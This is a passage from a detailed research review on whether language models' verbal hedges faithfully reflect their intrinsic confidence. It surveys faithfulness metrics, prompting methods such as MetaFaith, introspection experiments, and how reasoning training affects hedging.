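A faithful model's stated confidence is exactly as calibrated and discriminating as its intrinsic confidence. How much faithfulness helps readers therefore depends on how good that intrinsic confidence is.

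In real models, faithfulness and calibration seem only loosely related. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and correlated each model's cMFG with the ECE of its intrinsic confidence. The correlation was between −0.25 and 0.25 for nine models. For the three smaller versions of Tulu 3, an open model, it was between 0.46 and 0.58, so these models tended to be more faithful on tasks where their confidence was worse calibrated.

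They also tried methods designed to improve calibration. One, Fact-and-Reflection, prompts the model with facts and reflective reasoning before extracting its confidence. It lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. A score that low is strange, because wording unrelated to confidence can't score below 0.5 if every bin contains answers. Either the model hedged the answers it was surest of, or empty bins distorted the score. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single fitted number, had mixed effects and raised cMFG on some tasks. The results support treating calibration and faithfulness as separate targets, but they are weaker evidence that improving calibration damages faithfulness.

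### The argument for faithful uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that researchers should make faithfulness a goal in its own right. They say that models cannot fully distinguish what they know from what they get wrong, so a model that avoids errors by declining to answer also withholds many right answers. The model could instead answer with a faithful hedge, which only has to match its own confidence and doesn't require it to know whether the answer is right. They limit the argument to factual questions with clear answers, and mainly to models that can't search the web or use other tools.

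They call their claim about separation a conjecture. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, and little from models getting better at telling what they don't know. Besides the AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 they collected from other studies, they cite three kinds of evidence. Probes trained to detect true statements generalise poorly. Models make some errors with high intrinsic confidence, as the repeater does. Training models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not carry over to factual errors, perhaps because a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

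They discuss the objection that the information may be in the model and that better probes will find it. They reply that this would require one representation of truth that works for every obscure fact, which they doubt, and that faithful hedging can use signals researchers already know how to extract. This is a fair reason to work on hedging now, but it doesn't show that separation has a ceiling, since we would also expect today's probes to fail if they were simply immature.

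### The price of declining to answer

Yona, Geva and Matias simulated 25,000 answers to estimate that cutting errors from 25% to 5% loses 52% of the right answers. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a distribution that leans high and for the wrong answers from one that leans low, with a large overlap. Then they rescaled the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration couldn't explain the result. The simulated model answered only when its confidence was above a threshold, which they raised until errors were down to 5%. The 52% loss was for an AUC of 0.71. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

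The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model at first gets 75 right and 25 wrong. After the cut, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines the other 59. About 12% of the answers a user sees are therefore still wrong. Lowering that share to 5%, with the same two distributions, would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers.

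The exact figures depend on the shape of the distributions, which were chosen to resemble published data, but real systems show the same pattern. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors declined often, and none combined broad coverage with few errors.

Hedging is meant to avoid this trade-off. Yona, Geva and Matias propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning those delivered without appropriate qualification. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. Declining to answer would withhold the right answers along with the wrong ones, whereas hedging suitably lets the model give them all while making clear that they are guesses.

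This leaves the trade-off to the reader. If she ignores every hedged answer, she still loses the same right answers as before, and if she accepts them all, she still accepts the same errors. She gains if she can check the doubtful answers, or if acting on a 60% chance makes sense in her situation. A student with a textbook can check an answer, but someone deciding at midnight whether to take a second tablet may have no way to.

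### Whether the reader wants to know the model's state

Yona, Geva and Matias define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They say users can act on this whether or not the model is right. But a person who asks about a drug dose wants to know whether the dose is correct. Knowing that the model would repeat its answer helps her only as evidence that the answer is correct, and the repeater shows how poor that evidence can be. The example of the answers held at 0.6 also assumes calibration, meaning that 60% of those answers are right.

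The paper compares a faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. But patients trust her because her firm diagnoses are usually right, and her sincerity would help them little if those diagnoses were often wrong.

They answer that faithfulness complements knowledge. They call confident errors that faithfully reflect the model's state "honest mistakes", and expect only better knowledge to remove them. Developers already have strong reasons to build more knowledgeable models, and faithful hedging deals with errors in answers where the model is uncertain. This claim is modest but sensible. How many errors faithful hedging covers is an empirical question, and in medicine or law the honest mistakes may do the most harm.

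Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which is one reason training on human preferences produces them. The paper sets creative tasks aside and argues that a model can flag one date or one line of code without cluttering the whole reply. This solves the problem of clutter, but a company whose users rate confident answers more highly still has a reason to train for confidence.

In their view, giving the model a search engine doesn't solve the problem either, because the model still has to decide when to search and which answer to use when a search result conflicts with its own. For these decisions, the model's confidence has to guide its actions but doesn't have to appear in the text.

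### Whether faithfulness is feasible

Matching a model's words to its confidence looks easier than determining what is true. The model only has to detect that its confidence in an answer is 0.6 and choose words to suit, whether or not such answers are right 60% of the time. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the confidence signal can be computed from the model's weights, and conclude that better architectures, data or training could in principle solve the problem.

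Faithfulness assumes that the model has a single level of confidence for its explanation to match. Gani and colleagues found that different estimators can give quite different confidences for the same text. Even a single measure, the number of contradictions between samples, depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero the samples nearly always agree, so the measure rates the model as confident in almost everything.

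Training on human feedback can make a model answer a question consistently when its answers were previously split. Under the formula, the model is then confident, so an unhedged answer is faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias regard this change as a loss because the earlier model often gives a better picture of what the model knows, and they call for training methods that preserve its uncertainty. But a trained model that hedged according to its earlier uncertainty would be unfaithful under the formula, which measures its present state.

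A researcher can also measure agreement across 20 sampled answers, but the model writes only one, and it has only the internal state of that run when it either writes "I think" or leaves it out. The next-token probabilities may contain nearly everything needed if the answer is one short word, but when the answer follows a long derivation, the relevant quantity is a sum over all the derivations the model might have written. The weights determine that sum, but a single run doesn't necessarily compute it.

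In reply to such doubts, the authors cite interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, as evidence that models contain confidence signals and that researchers can extract them. They also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, even while making more factual errors. The evidence on reasoning models is mixed, however, because Gani and colleagues scored faithfulness directly and found that reasoning training alone did not improve it.

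They also concede that a model might learn to imitate faithful hedging, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Repeated answers often disagree on such questions, so the model could get a respectable cMFG without using its own uncertainty. Distinguishing imitation from faithful hedging takes experiments that intervene on the model's internal state and check whether its hedges change.

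## What it means for a model to calibrate itself

Steyvers and colleagues matched hedges to confidence using a program that read the model's confidence and then chose between "I am sure" and "I am not sure". A model that calibrates itself would do this matching alone. But every model gets some outside help, because people train it and write its prompts, so a definition of self-calibration has to specify which help is allowed.

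### Degrees of outside help

| Arrangement | What the helper supplies | Self-calibration, loose reading | Self-calibration, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program reads the model's confidence and picks the wording | The uncertainty of this answer, and the hedge | No | No |
| A prompt asks for hedges | A general instruction | Yes | No |
| Trainers use reference answers | Which earlier answers were right | Yes | Yes, if the model then hedges unasked |
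| Trainers use the model's own signals | How far its earlier answers agreed | Yes | Yes, if the model then hedges unasked |
| The model hedges unprompted, in a single pass, in ordinary use | Nothing about its confidence | Yes | Yes |

In the loose sense, a model calibrates itself if nothing outside it measures its confidence in an answer and chooses the words. In the strict sense, it must also express uncertainty without being asked, while it writes the answer, in ordinary conversation.

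Under the loose reading, a model can receive help and still count as calibrating itself, as long as the help contains no information about the answer at hand. The instruction "Say so when you are unsure" qualifies because it is the same for every question, so the model still has to work out which answers to hedge. A company could add that instruction to every conversation without users noticing. The strict reading matters because most people don't ask an assistant how sure it is, so an ability that appears only on request does little for them.

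Whether a model calibrates itself is harder to decide when it learned to hedge in training. Suppose trainers sample twenty answers to each of several thousand questions, count how many agree, and train the model to hedge accordingly. Once in use, the model writes its hedges without any sampling. It calibrates itself on both readings, provided its hedges still match its confidence on new questions, where it can't rely on memorized labels. It did learn to hedge from an outside program, but models learn everything they do from training, including the assured tone of a default explanation, so excluding learned hedging would leave nothing to call self-calibration.

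A stronger concern is that the labels go out of date. Yona and colleagues point out that the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, while the training examples stay fixed. The model can therefore learn to express doubt it doesn't have, for example by writing "I don't know" about a fact it does know.

In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence, and a separately prompted language model then rewrites the text with hedges that match the scores. Separating the steps lets a developer change the hedging style without retraining the model. On the loose reading, the scores count as self-calibration but the hedges don't, because a separate step chooses them. That step relies only on the scores, though, and has no access to the first model's internal state.

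### Privileged access

A model that hedges without being asked may be reacting only to how obscure the question looks. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes between the information an error predictor gets from the question and the information it gets from the model. Predictors that relied heavily on the question often failed on new kinds of data.

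Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) developed the usual test, which compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it from the same data. For example, a model might complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its answer would be. The correct prediction is "u", and the model has to give it without writing out any reasoning.

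They trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of such facts about its own answers, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama's predictions about itself were right 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so it should have done at least as well as Llama if the facts were all that mattered. General ability can't explain Llama's advantage, because when both models predicted GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

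In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by training it further on answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

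The result closest to faithful hedging concerns the spread of a model's answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it should give "a" with a probability of 70%. On a task like this, training Llama on its own answers cut the average gap between its probabilities and the correct ones from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's answers cut the gap only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so Llama can't have learned the spread from them.

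Binder and colleagues had much less success with long answers. Their models couldn't beat a simple baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama (74.5% right, against 76.5% for GPT-4o). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating its answer internally and then identifying a property of that answer, which would only work for answers of a few words, and explanations are usually a paragraph long.

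### The objection from similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose Llama is asked how it would answer a question and only guesses at a sensible answer. The guess comes from the same weights as its real answers, so it will tend to match them better than GPT-4o's guess does, even if Llama has no special knowledge of itself.

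To control for this, they compared 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting point. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and a faulty one, measured which sentence it gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. A model with privileged access should give replies that match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin, but the models' replies did not. Within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never rose above 0.25. A simpler task, choosing the more likely next word, gave the same result.

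The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and without that training Binder and colleagues' models did poorly too. The remaining dispute is whether the advantage after training reflects anything more than a model's similarity to itself. *Looking Inward* lacks the comparison that could settle this, which is to train a nearly identical model to predict the first. The answer may matter less for hedging than for a theory of introspection, because a model that could simulate its own range of answers would have what it needs to hedge faithfully, even if another model could simulate them too.

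Studies from 2026 also disagree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour better than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Written-out reasoning might account for some of this advantage in reasoning models, but the Gemma 3 models, which aren't reasoning models, showed it too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when it repeated the cross-training test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about the models' behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict more of it. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions by an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record.

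### Whether a model knows better than others when it is right

Most of these experiments test quirks of behaviour, but a reader mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors were shown the models' answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. When they were shown only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen did about equally well, at 78.2%.

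These two figures are weak evidence of equality because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always output "right" would score about the same. Xiao and colleagues report similar results in other settings, but the AUC is a better test.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes instead of written predictions, and scored them by AUC. Two probes predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly, one from the target's own hidden state at the end of the question and the other from a different model's hidden state at the same point. Across whole test sets, the target's own state gave no reliable advantage. But the models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed.

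They therefore looked separately at the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On factual questions, the model's own state now predicted its success better than other models' states did. The gain on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC averaged over layers, in a comparison that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B. In mathematics there was no gain, and on one of the two problem sets the other models' states usually predicted success better. Perhaps models differ more in which facts they remember than in which arithmetic problems they can solve.

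Selecting questions on which the two models disagree probably makes the factual gain look larger than it is. When the other model succeeds on these questions, the target model fails, so any sign of success in the other model's hidden state predicts the wrong result for the target. Still, the gain would be hard to explain if the hidden states held only public information about the question. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it writes.

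### How a model computes the confidence it states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated what a model uses to state its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own short answer, then a line break, then instructions to state its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the instructions, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and store the result. If it does the latter, there should be a trace right after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so its state at the line break can't depend on instructions that come later.

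The researchers found that the model's hidden state at the line break after its answer affected the confidence it later stated. Shifting that state along a direction that separates confident from doubtful cases raised or lowered the stated confidence, but the same shift one token later had no effect. When they replaced the state after a confident answer with the state from after a doubtful one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

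In a shorter version of the prompt, blocking access to the line break from the position where the model states its confidence changed up to about 21% of the stated values. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. So the model mostly seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already made. Results were broadly similar in a smaller Qwen model and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

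Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of its variation, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These results suggest that a model might hedge more accurately in a sentence after its answer. In "I think it was Fuji", the hedge comes before the answer, when the model hasn't yet stored its evaluation of that answer. Interventions just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, and the signal there was much weaker. However, Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence ratings and didn't test hedges in prose.

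They leave open whether this process is introspection in a strong sense, and cite Jack Lindsey's 2025 Anthropic report as evidence that models have some introspective awareness. Yona and colleagues list his method, concept injection, as one way to check whether a model detects its own state or only imitates the style of hedging. Many researchers have since studied the question, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites follow-up studies, including one subtitled "A reality check".

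### Changing the stated confidence from outside

Smaller models' stated confidence often doesn't reflect information in their hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes on those hidden states had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence was close to chance.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They asked two models with 3 billion parameters to rate their wrong answers from 0 to 99, then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. In some cases the model became much less confident. By comparing its internal activity before and after the swap, they traced the inflated ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed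 about three quarters of the model's preference for high ratings.

Adjusting ten of these components while the model gave its rating improved calibration substantially. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.49 to 0.11. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the components' output with a fixed average lowered it from 0.57 to 0.02. A milder adjustment left ECE higher, at 0.06, but gave a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161). The strongest correction seems to have made the ratings more alike, which improves calibration but weakens discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

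Ji and colleagues (2025) also steer a model's hidden states to make its words match its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues object that this works only for open-weight models, and that it is hard to extend to new contexts because it depends on probes built in advance.

A model isn't calibrating itself if a program measures the uncertainty of each answer and steers the model to match, because the program is then indirectly choosing the wording. Zhao and colleagues' adjustment is a borderline case. It is the same for every answer, so it resembles a small permanent change to the model, and the differences between ratings still come from the model.

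### Whether a useful report has to be introspective

A reader may not care why a model hedges. If it hedges on obscure questions because it has learned that similar models often get them wrong, its hedges still show the reader which answers are most worth checking. Professional forecasters improve in a similar way, by recording their predictions and correcting for their habitual errors.

Xiao and colleagues' main result supports this reply. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the records of eight different models, showing it questions, answers and whether each answer was right. When it judged answers by Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on Llama's record alone. It also gave well-calibrated confidences for Qwen3-32B, a model whose record it had never seen, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.073 for Qwen's own probabilities. The trained model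 is a separate program here, but the skill doesn't require one, and a model could learn to apply it to its own answers.

Such a model could calibrate itself, even on the strict reading, without any privileged access, but it would have two weaknesses. First, what it learned from one set of questions might not carry over to another. Xiao and colleagues' predictor generalised less well to new sets of questions than to new models, and needed some examples from the new set to correct its calibration. Second, its hedges would be unfaithful whenever the model's knowledge departed from the usual pattern, for instance when it knew an obscure fact well or was unsure of a famous one. Those are the questions on which to test whether a model's hedges follow its own uncertainty, because the confidence suggested by the question's appearance differs from the model's actual confidence.

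## Asking a model to show its uncertainty

The simplest way to get a model to hedge is to tell it to. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu and colleagues added a sentence to each question telling the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain. Asked who wrote the screenplay of the film *Partner*, GPT-4o mini replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." The screenwriter was Bernardo Bertolucci, but the hedge was roughly right. Its wording had a decisiveness of 0.25, and the model's intrinsic confidence was 0.10 because few of the 20 other answers it gave were consistent with this one. Asked who produced the film *Yuva*, the same model with the same instruction replied "A.R. Rahman" without hedging, although its confidence was only 0.40 and the answer was wrong.

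Prompts can make models hedge more, but it is harder to get them to hedge the answers they are least sure of. The usual faithfulness scores don't distinguish these two effects very well.

### Plain instructions

The researchers tested 16 models on ten sets of up to 1,000 questions, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models rarely hedged, and each model's average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. They then tried four instructions. One was the sentence about hedging precisely, and the others asked the model to be faithful to its "GENUINE" confidence, to express confidence as a human would, or to rely on its own perception.

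With the best prompt for each model and question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These figures are a little too favourable, since the researchers picked the best prompts using the same scores they reported. The wording of the instruction hardly mattered, as none of the four versions was consistently best and all had nearly the same effect in a regression.

More elaborate prompts added little. The researchers tested twelve strategies in addition to the plain instruction, using five models and three sets of factual questions. They gave the model worked examples, promised it a reward for matching its words to its confidence, or told it to imagine being a light bulb that dims when it is unsure. The best strategies raised a model's average score by up to 0.08. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a shy personality lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.55.

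Gains of this size are hard to interpret because hedging unrelated to the model's confidence also raises cMFG. Wording every answer as 90% likely gives a score of 0.59 under the formula given earlier, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 may mean only that the model sounds slightly more cautious about everything.

The score can also penalise a model for honestly admitting that it doesn't know. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini who wrote *The New Troy*, which is by Alexandre Dumas, it replied that the author was uncertain. Because its other replies were much the same, the formula gave the model a confidence of 1, and the reply scored only 0.35 for faithfulness.

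### MetaFaith

Liu and colleagues suspected that models hedge badly because they are poor at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Their method, MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions for another. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of the task and a strategy, and each model wrote ten prompts for that strategy. A developer can use any of these as a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The method requires no training and no access to the model's internals, so it also works with closed models.

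They tried three strategies:

- The model reflects on how sure it is before it answers.
- The prompt tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately detect its own confidence.
- The prompt tells the model this and adds a list of hedges with probabilities, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.51 for "about even" and 0.11 for "highly unlikely". The probabilities come from a survey of how people interpret such phrases.

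The third strategy worked best. Across the ten sets of questions, it raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.24 over the plain instruction and by up to 0.30 over no instruction. The researchers also tested the parts of this strategy separately on PopQA. The ranges in the table cover the prompts written by the two models.

| cMFG on PopQA | Plain instruction | With hedge list | With claim of self-awareness | With both |
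|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Either part on its own gives at least half of the gain. Oddly, telling a model that it knows its own confidence helps, even though this gives it no new information about that confidence. The claim may get the model to use a signal it already had, or it may just make the model hedge more. The highest score in the table, 0.75, is also the score of the model described earlier that presents every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers would help settle which explanation is right.

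Three graduate students who work on language models compared answers written with MetaFaith prompts to answers written with the plain instruction. In 83% of 120 comparisons, they judged that the MetaFaith answers communicated the model's confidence more helpfully, reliably and informatively, and they mostly agreed with each other. But they saw three answers from each version, which gave them some idea of how consistent the model was, whereas an ordinary reader sees only one. They also didn't have to make any decisions based on the answers.

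The prompts probably reduce accuracy slightly. The 2025 paper reports that they largely preserve it, but when Liu and colleagues tested them again in their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.55 to 0.51 for Qwen3 8B. Llama lost about one right answer in ten, and Qwen about one in fourteen.

In the same test, average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen. The Llama comparison may not be sound, because its ten starting scores are identical to the best-prompt cMFG scores in the 2025 paper, although the new table labels them cMFG*. If they are actually cMFG scores, the gain of 0.07 comes from comparing two different measures.

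### Scores of leading models

The 2026 paper also applied MetaFaith prompts to three large commercial models. Averaged over the ten sets of questions, the results were:

| Model | cMFG* | Lowest and highest set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.62–0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.55–0.77 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.77 | 0.69 |

These models answer far more questions correctly than the small ones, but their wording is not much more faithful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 with the same kind of prompt, though it answered only 28% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 got its lowest score on PopQA, whose subjects are often obscure and where hedges should be most useful.

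The scores come from models told to hedge, with some of the best prompts available. In ordinary use their wording may well be less faithful, as it was for nearly all the models in the 2025 study. A cMFG* of 0.70 is also hard to judge without knowing the range of the model's confidence. The scores predate newer models from OpenAI and Google. Independent tests would be valuable, because the same Yale researchers helped develop the prompts and the refined score and carried out the comparison.

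### Whether a model uses hedges consistently

All these scores depend on how a person would read a hedge. Models may use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.8, a reader who learned this pattern could interpret its answers correctly, even though its faithfulness score would be poor. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

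They define the marker internal confidence of a hedge as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, within one set of questions:

marker internal confidence = sum of the model's confidence in those sentences ÷ number of those sentences

Suppose a model answering trivia questions writes "I think" in four sentences, and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.8. If it writes "possibly" in three sentences with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the value for "possibly" is 0.5. These values help a reader only if they stay about the same on other subjects and differ clearly from one hedge to another.

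Liu and Cohan calculated them for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They ignored hedges that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated having no hedge as a separate marker.

The values were fairly stable within one set of questions. When the researchers used values from part of a set to predict the model's confidence in the rest, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they used values from a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If "I think" meant 0.8 on trivia, an error of 0.26 would put the model's confidence on another subject at about 0.54, or close to 1.

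The hedges also had similar values. Liu and Cohan measured their spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was between 0.08 and 0.29, and lowest for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's hedges had an average value of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a reader would learn very little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

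Liu and Cohan argue that the models' confidence didn't cause this bunching, because confidence ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 on most tasks. But a few very uncertain answers are enough to produce that range. If a model is about 0.9 confident in most of its answers, its average confidence will be near 0.9 for most hedges, however it chooses them. Its confidence would also be easy to predict from any hedge, so the stability within a task may be less impressive than it looks. The two Gemini 3 models had both the smallest errors and the most tightly bunched hedges, which fits this explanation.

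The order of the hedges seemed more consistent, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For most models, hedges with higher values on one set of questions tended to have higher values on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or more. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed high for Qwen3-1.7B, at 0.78.

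A reader can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but usually much less from which hedge it uses. Such a coarse signal can still be useful, as it was in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where the opening phrases were matched to the model's confidence.

What a hedge means also depends on how hard the subject is. For several models, the confidence that went with a given hedge was positively correlated (above 0.6) with the model's accuracy on a set of questions. "I think" tends to go with more confidence on easy subjects than on hard ones. To interpret it, a reader would need to know how good the model is at the subject, which is often what the reader hoped to learn from the hedge.

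Liu and Cohan tried a metacognitive prompt with four models, and it made the bunching worse. The coefficient of variation fell for all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the prompt had made the models choose hedges according to their confidence, the values would probably have spread out. This supports the suspicion that metacognitive prompts raise faithfulness scores partly by making models hedge more in general.

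### Reasoning models

Writing out its working might help a reasoning model detect its own uncertainty. Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording of this working reflects the model's confidence, using seven models and five sets of questions. The questions covered mathematics, science, law, multi-step stories and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They divided the working into steps and compared how decisively each step was worded with three estimates of the model's confidence in it.

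The estimates are the three mentioned earlier: one uses hidden states and token probabilities, one uses token probabilities alone, and one uses repeated sampling. The first also carries over some confidence from earlier steps. Repeated sampling is difficult when the working is long because a model rarely takes the same steps twice. Gani and colleagues therefore kept everything the model had written before a given step, had it continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

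Which model was more faithful also depended on how confidence was estimated. With the two estimates that use token probabilities, a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B (0.77 against 0.73, and 0.78 against 0.76). With repeated sampling, QwQ-32B scored slightly higher (0.67 against 0.66). The correlation between decisiveness and confidence over whole reasoning traces was 0.63 with token probabilities alone and 0.10 with repeated sampling.

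Token probabilities may overstate how well the models' language matches their confidence, because they measure how predictable the wording is as well as how sure the model is of the content. A hesitant phrase such as "wait, maybe" could have many likely alternatives, which would lower the token probabilities just where the text sounds less decisive. Repeated sampling is less sensitive to wording, and by that measure the models' language was only weakly related to their confidence.

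Gani and colleagues tested whether reasoning training helps by comparing two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The table shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, before and after that training. Confidence in the table is the estimate that includes hidden states.

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* |
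|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

After training, the models wrote much longer reasoning with more hesitation and self-correction, but their confidence stayed about the same, so they sounded less sure than they were. A model that learns from another model's reasoning may pick up its hesitant style, whether or not that style matches its own confidence.

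Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 0.9 because it hardly hedged and its confidence was nearly always high. The training lowered that score by adding hesitation. The results show that reasoning training doesn't automatically make a model's words follow its confidence, but they don't show that the original models were good at matching the two.

Other training had the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B is already a reasoning model, and its written reasoning sounded much less certain than its token probabilities implied. A version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sounded more certain and had lower token confidence. It scored a cMFG* of 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. The effect of training on a stronger model's reasoning seems to depend on the model and the training method.

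Gani and colleagues tested an instruction to express confidence based on the model's own perception, both alone and combined with the best MetaFaith strategy. Accuracy improved, most clearly with the combination, but average cMFG* hardly changed, whichever estimate they used.

Prompts may still improve the explanation a reader sees. Gani and colleagues scored the working, not the final answer, and a model that writes "wait, maybe" while trying out an idea isn't necessarily expressing how sure it is of its conclusion. Many assistants hide their working or show only a summary. A system prompt might change how a model words its final answer without changing how it works through the problem. Qwen3 8B's improvement from 0.54 to 0.63 with MetaFaith prompts was measured on its answers.

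### Stated numbers and words

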